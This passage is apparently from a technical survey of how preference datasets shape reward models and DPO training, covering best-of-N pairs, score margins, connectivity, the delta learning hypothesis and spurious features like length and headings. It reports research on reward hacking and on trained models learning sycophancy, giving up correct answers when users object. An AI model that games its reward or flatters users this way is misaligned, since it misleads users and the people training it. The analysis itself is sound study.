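The reward model scores a long wrong answer slightly above a short correct one, because being long adds 2.23 points and being correct adds 2.20. A model given the same two features put no weight on length when labellers who cared only about correctness judged the same pairs. A better reward model or a longer list of measured features would not remove the weight on length here, because length does predict the label.

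If a yes-or-no feature is independent of the other features within each generator, having it raises an answer's score by the feature's log-odds under the strong generator minus its log-odds under the weak one. A rare feature can therefore add a lot to the score. If the strong generator opens 20% of its answers with a heading and the weak one opens 1% that way, a heading adds 3.2 points, more than a correct answer does.

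Real reward models pick up such cues. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes one that learned to use surface cues that predicted the chosen response in a public dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2. A good fit to the data doesn't prevent this. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a habitual preference for familiar formats or concise answers, even when it isn't what people would prefer on reflection.

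Pukdee and colleagues suggest using conditional independence as a diagnostic. They warn that the Bradley–Terry model may fit badly when the two responses depend on each other, for example because somebody edited the rejected response to produce the chosen one. This advice could be misleading when the concern is spurious features. An edit that corrects only a wrong date violates independence but keeps length and style almost constant, whereas responses from two unrelated generators satisfy independence but can differ in every respect. Showing that pairs have the Bradley–Terry form therefore doesn't show that the resulting scores measure quality.

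The formula also indicates how to build better data. To teach a target score $r^*$, Pukdee and colleagues show, the chosen and rejected distributions should satisfy

$$p_+(y \mid x) = e^{r^*(x,y)}\,p_-(y \mid x).$$

In this design, two responses of equal quality are equally over-represented among the chosen responses, whatever their style. Responses from two language models will almost never meet this condition, but responses from one model that have been selected for quality come much closer.

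### Best-of-N pairs

Best-of-N selects from a single generator's responses. Developers who use it to build preference pairs usually take the rejected response from the same batch of $N$. Best-vs-Random uses a random one of the other $N-1$ responses, and Best-vs-Worst uses the lowest-ranked one. *West-of-N*, for example, trains reward models on the best and worst candidates in a pool.

Neither rule produces data in exact Bradley–Terry form if the judge never makes a mistake. The better response in a pair is always the chosen one, so $\omega$ is always 0 or 1. The sigmoid only approaches those values, so training can always lower the loss by pushing the scores further apart. The two responses also aren't independent, because the rejected one can't be better than the best of its own batch.

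Two reference variants avoid the problem by breaking that link. Best-vs-Independent compares the best of $N$ with a fresh response from the same generator, and Best-vs-Worst-Independent compares it with the worst of a separate batch. The independently drawn response sometimes beats the best of $N$, so both datasets contain some pairs in which the rejected response is better, and these reversed pairs keep the scores finite. They make up $1/(N+1)$ of Best-vs-Independent pairs, or a third when $N=2$.

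The log-ratio theorem gives the score for Best-vs-Independent. Let $F$ be a response's quantile, the share of the generator's responses to the same prompt that are no better than it. All $N$ draws fall at or below quantile $F$ with probability $F^N$. If each individual response is rare, differentiating shows that a response at quantile $F$ is $N F^{N-1}$ times as likely to be the best of $N$ as to come up in a single draw. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves a formula of this form. The learned score is therefore

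$$r(x,y) = \log\big(N F^{N-1}\big) = \log N + (N-1)\log F.$$

The term $\log N$ cancels when two responses are compared. The margin, meaning the gap in score, between a response at quantile 0.9 and one at quantile 0.5 is

$$(N-1)\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.59\,(N-1).$$

This margin is 0.59 for $N=2$ and 4.11 for $N=8$. In pairs of these two responses, the better one is chosen 64% of the time when $N=2$ and 98% of the time when $N=8$. For Best-vs-Worst-Independent, the same calculation gives a score of $(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$, up to an additive constant, and margins of 2.20 for $N=2$ and 15.4 for $N=8$.

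Both formulas increase with $F$, so they rank responses in order of true quality. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, similarly find that best-of-N sampling from a language model gives essentially the same distribution of answers as reinforcement learning from human feedback would after an order-preserving transformation of the reward.

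The sizes of the gaps, however, depend on $N$ and on the generator. For a stronger generator, the same two responses might stand at quantiles 0.5 and 0.1. With $N=2$, the margin between them would then rise from 0.59 to $\log 5$, or 1.61, even though the texts and people's opinions of them have not changed. The choice of $N$ and generator therefore matters to a developer who reads the score gap as a measure of how many people prefer one response to the other, although a developer interested only in the order of responses could ignore it, given a perfect judge, enough data and a flexible enough model.

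The assumption that individual responses are rare is reasonable for long answers at ordinary temperatures, but it fails for short answers or at temperatures near zero. If a generator gives only two answers, each half the time, the exact margin is $\log(2^N-1)$, or 5.54 for $N=8$. The formula for rare responses, applied to their quantiles of 1 and 0.5, gives 4.85. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that a widely used formula for how far best-of-N moves a model from its original distribution can be much further off. In one example, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula's value grows without limit as $N$ increases.

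The reference variants also approximate ordinary best-of-N pairs if scores are bounded. As $N$ grows, the scores learned from Best-vs-Random pairs approach those learned from Best-vs-Independent pairs. The average squared difference in their margins shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$, and for Best-vs-Worst and its reference it shrinks exponentially. This average is taken over pairs in the dataset, so it barely reflects comparisons that best-of-N seldom produces. At large $N$, the formulas also give margins beyond any fixed limit, and the limit then determines many of the margins.

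### Wider margins and fewer kinds of comparison

Responses are easier to rank when their scores are far apart, because an error in the estimated gap can't reverse two responses unless it is larger than the true gap. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by replacing a set of target scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. Reward models trained on the evenly spaced scores ranked responses much more accurately when data was scarce. The advantage was largest for the closest pairs and shrank as the dataset grew.

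Their second factor, connectivity, measures how well the training comparisons cover the distinctions that matter in the test. Write $\Delta f$ for the difference that a score function $f$ assigns to a pair. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all pairs of score functions $f$ and $g$ that the model could represent, of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}.$$

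Connectivity near zero means that two score functions can agree almost perfectly on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. Connectivity is in effect a graded version of positivity. For example, the differences in two features, such as accuracy and thoroughness, may have correlation $\rho$ in the training pairs. If these differences vary independently in the test pairs, with the same spread, and scores are linear in the features, connectivity is $1-\rho$. It falls to 0.1 at a correlation of 0.9, and to zero when the two features always move together.

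Increasing $N$ widens the margins but concentrates the comparisons at the top of the generator's range. The figures below are for Best-vs-Independent pairs with individually rare responses.

| N | Margin, quantile 0.9 against 0.5 | Pairs whose rejected response is better | Pairs with both responses below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 33% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 20% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 4.11 | 11% | 0.2% |
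| 16 | 8.82 | 6% | 0.0008% |

At large $N$, Best-vs-Independent compares every other response only with the top one, so the comparisons form a star. Two mediocre responses can still be ranked through their results against the top one, but both lose to it nearly every time, so their order depends on rare upsets. Best-vs-Worst is more extreme, because its pairs approach a single comparison between the best and worst possible responses and leave out the ones in between. The theoretical lower bound on connectivity falls exponentially with $N$ for both rules. For Best-vs-Independent the upper bound levels off, which is consistent with the star staying connected.

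Pukdee and colleagues changed connectivity directly by making the rejected responses easier or harder to beat while keeping the target scores fixed. Connectivity was highest when the rejected responses were drawn from a nearly uniform distribution, and it collapsed when they were very easy or very hard to beat. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already wide.

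They also estimated both quantities on real datasets. Using the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, they trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (which concerns harmful responses) and SHP (which draws its preferences from votes on Reddit). The test pairs all came from UltraFeedback, and a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model labeled them.

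| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety-oriented datasets despite its smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. But the four datasets also differ in prompts, generators and labellers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of connectivity, and PKU-SafeRLHF did no worse than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. It is also puzzling that UltraFeedback scored less than 0.001 against its own test set, since connectivity is by definition 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution. Either the two sets of pairs differ more than expected despite sharing a name, or the estimate is very noisy with so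 many dimensions. The measure may still be useful for rough comparisons between datasets.

### How many responses to draw

Follow-up experiments varied $N$ on the same kind of synthetic task, with 16 prompts, 16 possible responses to each and a known true score. With few Best-vs-Independent pairs, larger values of $N$ gave more accurate reward models. With 8,192 or more pairs, $N=2$ matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it led $N=8$ by up to 10 percentage points. This task has only 1,920 distinct comparisons, so the largest dataset covers each about 68 times on average, far more than any dataset of real text does.

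The results on real prompts were less pronounced. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model picked the best of each batch, and the test measured agreement with that same judge. Larger $N$ again helped when pairs were scarce. A dataset of 2,048 pairs at $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at $N=2$, but required twice as many responses (32,768 instead of 16,384). However, $N=2$ never overtook the larger values, possibly because the test pairs did not cover the generator's whole range evenly, which would make poor connectivity less harmful. Best-vs-Worst did better than Best-vs-Random with few pairs and about equally well with many. Three other generators gave the same broad pattern with more noise.

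Whether to use a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when generation is expensive depends on whether a label means a finished pair or a single human judgement. Finding the best of 16 responses by a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 such pairs would require 30,720 human judgements, nearly four times as many as 8,192 pairs at $N=2$. A large $N$ saves human effort only if people can pick a winner from a long list much faster than they can make those 15 comparisons, as they may be able to with images.

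A developer can also change the generator's distribution. The between-mass of two responses is the share of the generator's responses that fall between them in quality. If the better response stays at a fixed quantile, the margin grows faster with $N$ when the between-mass is larger. For Best-vs-Independent, the growth rate is the logarithm of the ratio of the two responses' quantiles, so it depends on where the responses fall in the distribution as well as on their between-mass. Responses at quantiles 0.9 and 0.5 have the same between-mass as responses at 0.5 and 0.1, but the margin for the second pair grows 2.7 times as fast.

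Another set of experiments tested the idea with 512 Best-vs-Random pairs at $N=4$. A filter made responses in one 30-percentile band of quality either more or less common before selection.

- On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses helped most, and adding high-scoring ones did substantial harm. This fits the theory if the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable answers, because mediocre answers lie between the two.
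- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose when middling responses became rarer and fell when high-scoring ones became more common. The generator was already strong, so its middling responses scored about as well as the correct answers in the test.
- On UltraFeedback, concentrating responses in the middle or near the top lowered accuracy, and thinning out the same regions raised it.

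The safety result is the clearest. To predict which band to thin out for GSM8K, a developer would have needed to know how the generator's scores compared with those in the test. The principle is therefore harder to apply in advance than it looks from the results.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The best-of-N theory assumes a noiseless oracle, a judge that knows every response's true quality. Real judges are much less reliable, and Anthropic's researchers, for example, often disagreed with the HH-RLHF crowdworkers. Many developers also use a reward model to select responses.

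If the judge is consistent but biased, the mathematics still holds with the judge's score in place of true quality, so the reward model learns the judge's ranking. For example, if a judge who likes long answers puts a long wrong answer at quantile 0.9 and a short correct one at 0.5, the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer by 0.59 points at $N=2$ and by 4.11 at $N=8$. A larger $N$ widens mistaken margins exactly as much as correct ones. An experiment in which the same judge labels both the training and the test pairs can't detect these mistakes. In the GSM8K experiment, the judge's scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily, and the test kept only pairs in which the correct answer scored at least two points higher.

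Random error has a different effect. Suppose the judge picks a winner from $N$ responses with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is the judge's own score for each response. This is Luce's choice rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. In any batch that contains both $y$ and $y'$, the odds of choosing $y$ and then drawing $y'$ at random as the rejected response, compared with the reverse, are

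$$\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y')}} = e^{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}.$$

The other responses in the batch cancel out. Best-vs-Random pairs then fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the learned margin equals the judge's own margin at every $N$. Drawing more responses still changes which pairs appear, but it no longer widens the gap between their scores. How much $N$ affects the margins therefore depends on how the judge errs, which a developer can measure by showing the judge the same batch more than once.

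## Experiments that change which models write the responses

Researchers can test these predictions by keeping a dataset's prompts, regenerating the responses with other models, and training on the result. Most experiments of this kind use DPO, which fits a score to the pairs even though it trains no separate reward model. If $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, the score of a response is

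$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. A response scores well when training has made it more probable. If the score comes to reward a habit of the chosen generator, the trained model picks up that habit, and researchers can measure it.

### The larger model's answer as the chosen one

Researchers usually build preference data by having several strong models answer each prompt and a judge rank the answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes a cheaper method, in which two models of different sizes from the same family answer each prompt. The larger model's answer is labeled chosen and the smaller model's rejected, without anyone comparing them. The hypothesis is that the difference in quality between the two responses, the delta, can improve a model that already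 writes better than either of the two models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the chosen responses, would make such a model worse.

Geng and colleagues mainly tested Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had not had preference training. Its developers' preference dataset has 271,000 prompts, responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters, and rankings by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but paired responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with responses from the 1.5B version. Training on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. On a second open model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, pairs from the same two generators raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

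The Allen Institute for AI used the rule on a larger scale for its Olmo 3 models, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones (*Olmo 3*, 2025). For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, training a development model to imitate the 32B responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas training it to prefer those responses to the 0.6B ones raised the score to 72.9. The developers compared several sources of pairs for the version that answers directly.

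| Preference data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer generators, ranked by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak generators always included and the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 |

The developers suspect that the newer generators brought no gain at first because nearly all of them were good, so the chosen and rejected responses differed little in quality. Widening that gap helped, but many pairs then differed in length too. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the length differences in the judged pairs were nearly as large. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the developers kept only pairs that differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on some mathematics benchmarks,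 but the resulting model, which wrote shorter responses, did better after the reinforcement learning that followed.

### Why weak pairs can improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues back the hypothesis with a theorem about logistic regression. A student and two teachers classify points, and each of the three is a direction in space. The closer its direction is to the true one, the more points it classifies correctly. Write $\alpha$ for the cosine of the angle between a model's direction and the true one, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Training makes the stronger teacher's label more probable and the weaker teacher's less probable. On average, this moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, which has a component of $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ along the true direction. That component is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however weak both are.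 In a space with enough dimensions, and with the right amount of training, the student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle u_0, u_\Delta \rangle.$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine, $u_0$ is the part of the student's direction perpendicular to the true direction, and $u_\Delta$ is the part of the teachers' difference perpendicular to the true direction. Teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 classify only 67% and 60% of points correctly, but they can improve a student that classifies 80% correctly.

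The right side of the condition is large when the difference between the teachers contains errors like those the student already makes. If the errors had random directions, it would be close to zero for most pairs of teachers, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. With language models, the directions may be related. For example, if larger models tend to write longer answers and the student already writes too much, the two errors point in the same direction.

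A small experiment in the same work shows that preference training can greatly amplify a small stylistic difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 5.9 bold headings per response. When Geng and colleagues trained it to imitate responses with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they trained it to prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training on the reverse preference gave an average of 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in both responses gave 6.1. They chose headings as a simple stand-in for quality, but the result is just as relevant to a spurious feature. A difference of one heading per pair was enough to produce these changes because it always matched which response was labeled as preferred.

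Real pairs are less consistent. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the generator-level delta, the gap in capability between two models, from the sample-level delta, the gap in quality within one pair. The sample-level delta can vary enormously across pairs from the same two generators. The smaller model sometimes gives the better answer, and the size rule then mislabels the pair. A habit that the larger model shows in almost every response can therefore correlate more closely with the label than quality does.

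Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average quality gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Training on responses from the 72B model paired with those from the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse. In those two runs, training lowered the probability of both responses, which may be especially harmful when both are much better than the model's own responses.

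### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a fixed pair of generators gives away. Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as being long, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be its feature rates in the chosen and rejected generators. Now guess that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both or neither have it. If $A$ is the probability that only the chosen response has the feature and $B$ the probability that only the rejected one does, this guess is right with probability

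$$A + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - A - B) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(A - B).$$

$A$ is $p_c$ minus the probability that both responses have the feature, and $B$ is $p_r$ minus the same amount, so $A - B = p_c - p_r$. If the rejected generator has the higher rate, the sensible guess is the response without the feature. Allowing for both cases gives their Proposition 1:

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

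Curci and colleagues assume that the two responses are independent, but the derivation above works without that assumption.

In the earlier two-generator example, the strong generator wrote long answers 80% of the time and the weak one 30%. If the strong generator's answer is always chosen, length alone predicts the label with accuracy $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. When labellers who cared only about correctness judged the same pairs, length predicted their labels with accuracy 0.60. So even with two generators, replacing the size rule with a good judge removes more than half of length's excess accuracy over 0.5.

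This kind of accuracy can understate the effect of a rare feature. In the earlier example, headings had feature rates of 20% and 1% and added 3.2 points to a score, but they predict the label with an accuracy of only 0.595 because most pairs contain no headings.

The bias can also be larger within one kind of prompt than across the whole dataset. Suppose the chosen generator uses bullet points in 70% of chat answers and 10% of mathematics answers, while the rejected generator uses them in 30% and 50%. If the dataset has equal numbers of chat and mathematics prompts, both generators use bullet points 40% of the time overall, and the formula gives an accuracy of 0.5, which is chance. But a model that reads the prompt can reach 0.7 on both kinds by learning to prefer responses with bullet points in chat and responses without them in mathematics.

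Pooling many generators replaces the fixed gap with an average:

$$\overline{\text{Acc}}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[p_c - p_r]\,\big|.$$

Three pairs of generators with gaps of +0.5, +0.1 and −0.3 have accuracies of 0.75, 0.55 and 0.65 when used separately. Mixed in equal parts, they have an average gap of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.55. The improvement comes from positive and negative gaps cancelling. If the better model writes longer answers in every pair, with gaps of +0.5, +0.3 and +0.1, mixing them gives an accuracy of 0.65, the average of the three separate accuracies. Curci and colleagues recognise this limit and treat it as a property of the available models, which a larger pool may not improve. The generators must also vary within each kind of prompt, since a pool that uses one pair for mathematics and another for chat keeps both shortcuts.

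### Single pairs against the original data

To test the theory, Curci and colleagues started from the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute. The dataset contains responses from many models, ranked by a language model. They kept the prompts, regenerated every response with one pair of models at a temperature of 0.2, and labelled the larger model's response as preferred. They trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each, using a form of DPO that divides each response's score by its length. They did this for five pairs of models: Qwen3 4B and 32B, each paired with Qwen3 0.6B; OLMo2 7B and 32B, each paired with OLMo2 1B; and Gemma2 27B, paired with Gemma2 9B.

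The table gives the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points. The last column describes pairs from nine generators without a judge.

| Trained model | Original data | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Mean of five single pairs | Nine generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | +0.46 | −0.14 | |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
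| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +1.14 | −2.99 | | |
| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | | |

The original data beat the first single pair on all seven models. It also beat the mean of the five pairs on every model that had all five, and by almost five points on OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model it was designed for. The result is weakest for Mistral, which the original data barely helped and which did slightly better with the Gemma2 pair. Some differences are also tiny. The last two entries for Mistral are effectively equal, because a single problem in HumanEval, a 164-problem programming benchmark, moves the seven-benchmark average by 0.09 points.

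Length explains only part of the deficit. The chosen response was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma2 pairs, compared with 55% of pairs in the original data and less than half in the two OLMo2 datasets. Yet the OLMo2 pairs lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's score, while the Qwen3 pairs raised it slightly.

Curci and colleagues therefore looked for other cues in answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems. They recorded 11 style features other than length, such as bold text, bullet points and the symbols around the final answer. A logistic regression was trained to distinguish chosen from rejected responses using only these features. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair of generators and 100% for another, where formatting alone was enough to identify the chosen response. These results show that a shortcut exists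 in mathematics answers from two single pairs, but they don't measure how much of it a pool of generators would remove.

The training runs support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model's DPO score puts the chosen response first, was about 27% higher for the single pairs, even though they produced worse benchmark results. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, arguing that the prompts and the underlying quality gap were the same in both settings. The prompts were the same, but the responses came from different models, so the quality gap may have differed. A judge's mistakes would also make the original labels harder to fit. The higher reward accuracy could therefore reflect either a shortcut or pairs that really are easier to tell apart.

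### More generators, or a judge as well?

The original dataset has both a judge and more generators than the single pairs, so its advantage could come from either or both. The nine-generator dataset helps separate the two by adding generators without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores in instruction-following, mathematics and programming. For each prompt, they drew two tiers and one model from each, and labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen. This closed 34% of the gap between single pairs and the original data for Qwen2-1.5B, 39% for Gemma2-2B and 16% for Qwen1.5-4B, but none of it for Mistral.

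Diversity alone therefore seems to help somewhat, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the nine generators also differ from the earlier ones in ability and in their distance from the trained models. The labels still depend entirely on which model wrote each response, so a model that recognised both generators in a pair could predict every label. The three middle-tier models make this harder, because each wrote chosen responses in some pairs and rejected responses in others. An earlier pool of seven generators, in which each model wrote only chosen or only rejected responses, gave smaller gains on three of the four trained models.

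A full test would cover every combination of one pair or many generators, with or without a judge. The missing combination is a single pair with a judge, which Geng and colleagues tried on Tülu. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen 2.5 pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule, so changing about a fifth of the labels brought no overall benefit in that setting.

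The two groups' results on OLMo2 models still conflict. Geng and colleagues matched the performance of the original preference data with a 7-billion-parameter model, while Curci and colleagues fell far short of it with a 1-billion-parameter model. The groups also used different generators (Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B are closer in size than most of the later pairs), benchmarks and training settings. Single-pair data was especially sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Curci and colleagues often found severe losses at higher rates, so they extended the search to lower rates for much of the regenerated data. The wider search should have favoured the single pairs, so it can't account for their poor results. Neither group varied the generators or the size of the trained model while keeping the rest of the other group's design fixed, so either difference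 may explain the conflict.

### A habit that is barely visible in the pairs

A generator can also pass on behaviour that hardly appears in the responses it wrote. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly and replied with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?". Olmo 3's 7B model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after it.

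Training only on the Qwen3 32B-over-0.6B pairs gave 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the difference must come from which model's responses were labeled as chosen. Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

Blank and colleagues then regenerated the responses with 15 pairs of generators drawn from nine models in three families. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the rates at which the chosen and rejected generators give in, $\ln(s_c/s_r)$ accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. This result resembles the log-ratio theorem but goes beyond it, because the theorem concerns the texts in the dataset and these texts contain almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the preference pairs come from conversations with more than one turn, and just 11 pairs involve a user correcting a fact.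 The regression may also be confounded, because larger models tend to give in more often and the ratio may partly reflect a gap in general ability.

An audit based on Proposition 1 would have missed the problem. A language model acting as judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones endorsed the user's stance. At those rates, endorsing the user's stance predicts the label with an accuracy of only 0.502. Blank and colleagues also tried filtering the data. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses matched the change that training had caused. Removing the top 60,000 pairs had little effect, and they conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. It took at least 75,000 random pairs to match the original model's rate.

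The contrast between the generators mattered more than the chosen responses alone. Imitating the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that train on contrasts between good and bad responses produced at least as large an increase as DPO. Judged pairs from a pool of 23 models also produced less than half of the full dataset's effect. On Tülu 3, the official judged data slightly reduced the rate of giving in, but regenerating its responses with the two Qwen3 models more than doubled the rate. These comparisons again change both the judge and the number of generators.

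### Predicting the label from the generator's name

*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the generators' identities alone predict human preferences between videos. Its predictor uses only the identities of the two models that made each pair, and picks the model that won more often against the other in the rest of the data.

| Benchmark of human video preferences | Generators | Accuracy from identity alone | Accuracy of VideoReward |
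|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% |

VideoReward, a reward model trained on human labels, had the best average on Li and colleagues' own tests. A few other reward models beat the identity predictor on the first two benchmarks. A reward model could score above 70% on these benchmarks just by recognising which generator made each video. This doesn't prove that the labels are biased, since people should prefer videos from better generators more often.

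Some evidence suggests that VideoReward relies on recognizing generators. On VBench-2.0, it rated the two generators from its training data above their human win rates and the two unfamiliar ones below theirs. With only four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight. Li and colleagues also trained reward models on pairs in which they had changed a single property, such as the order of the frames. Dropping all the pairs that substituted a weaker generator lowered the reward model's scores on three human-preference benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points, so most of what it learned didn't depend on differences between generators.

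Comparing GPT-4o's preferences with the size rule is a narrower version of this test on text. The rule always picks the response from the larger of two Qwen 2.5 models, and it matches GPT-4o's preference 80.5% of the time. The formatting classifier shows that text can also reveal which model generated it, because in single-pair data the chosen response is always the larger model's. Recognizing a model among many, or on open-ended prompts, is harder than telling two apart on school mathematics.

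### Responses from the model being trained

When one generator writes both responses, its identity can't predict the label. Many developers use the model they are about to train as that generator. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with several others, using six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10,000 prompts at a time. In this approach, the model in training wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In other datasets, GPT-4o or a larger open model wrote the chosen response and the model in training wrote the rejected one. In a third group of datasets, a reward model picked from the responses of six or 11 models.

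The choice of which models wrote the responses made almost no difference on general benchmarks but a large difference to safety, which Wang, Chen and colleagues measured by how often adversarial prompts drew a fully harmful answer. That rate was lowest when the trained model wrote both responses, higher with the pools, and highest when a stronger model's responses were paired directly with the trained model's own. With GPT-4o writing the chosen responses, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses by a wide margin. Rapid fitting alone would be ambiguous, as it was in the experiments with single pairs, but the poor safety here makes it more plausible that the model learned a stylistic shortcut.

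One generator did better than 11, which complicates the case for pooling. The result makes sense if the harm comes from an association between generator and label. A reward model choosing from a mixed pool will pick the better generators' responses more often, so some of that association remains.

However, own-model pairs could also have an advantage because they consist of texts that the model in training is likely to write. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating this property, because one model writes both responses in every pair it compares. For each prompt, either the model in training or the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote five responses, and the reward model ArmoRM selected the best and the worst. The stronger model's pairs produced a higher win rate when the trained model was a version of Mistral 7B with little earlier post-training. Own-model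 pairs did better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had much more post-training. Who writes the responses can therefore matter even when it reveals nothing about the label, and the better choice depends on the model in training. Both studies measured the behaviour of trained language models, so a separate reward model, which doesn't write responses, might not benefit from own-model pairs in the same way.

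*InCo-DPO* also splits a single response between two models. The stronger model writes the first two, four or eight tokens, and the model in training finishes the answer. Even these short openings raised ArmoRM's scores substantially. A good opening may lead the weaker model to a better answer, or ArmoRM may give higher scores to the way the stronger model begins. In the second case, fewer than ten tokens would be enough to introduce a spurious feature into the dataset.

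## Experiments on sampling temperature and on how pairs are picked

Even when one model writes both responses in a pair, the developer has to choose a sampling temperature and, if the model writes more than two responses to a prompt, a rule for picking the pair. Both choices affect which differences between responses appear in the dataset.

### What temperature does to a pair

Suppose a model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ at temperature 1. At temperature $T$, the probability becomes

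$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A sampling temperature $T$ below 1 sharpens the distribution and a temperature above 1 flattens it, without changing the ranking of the tokens by probability. In this example, the model can write the usual word, an equally good synonym or a wrong word.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual word | 91% | 70% | 52% |
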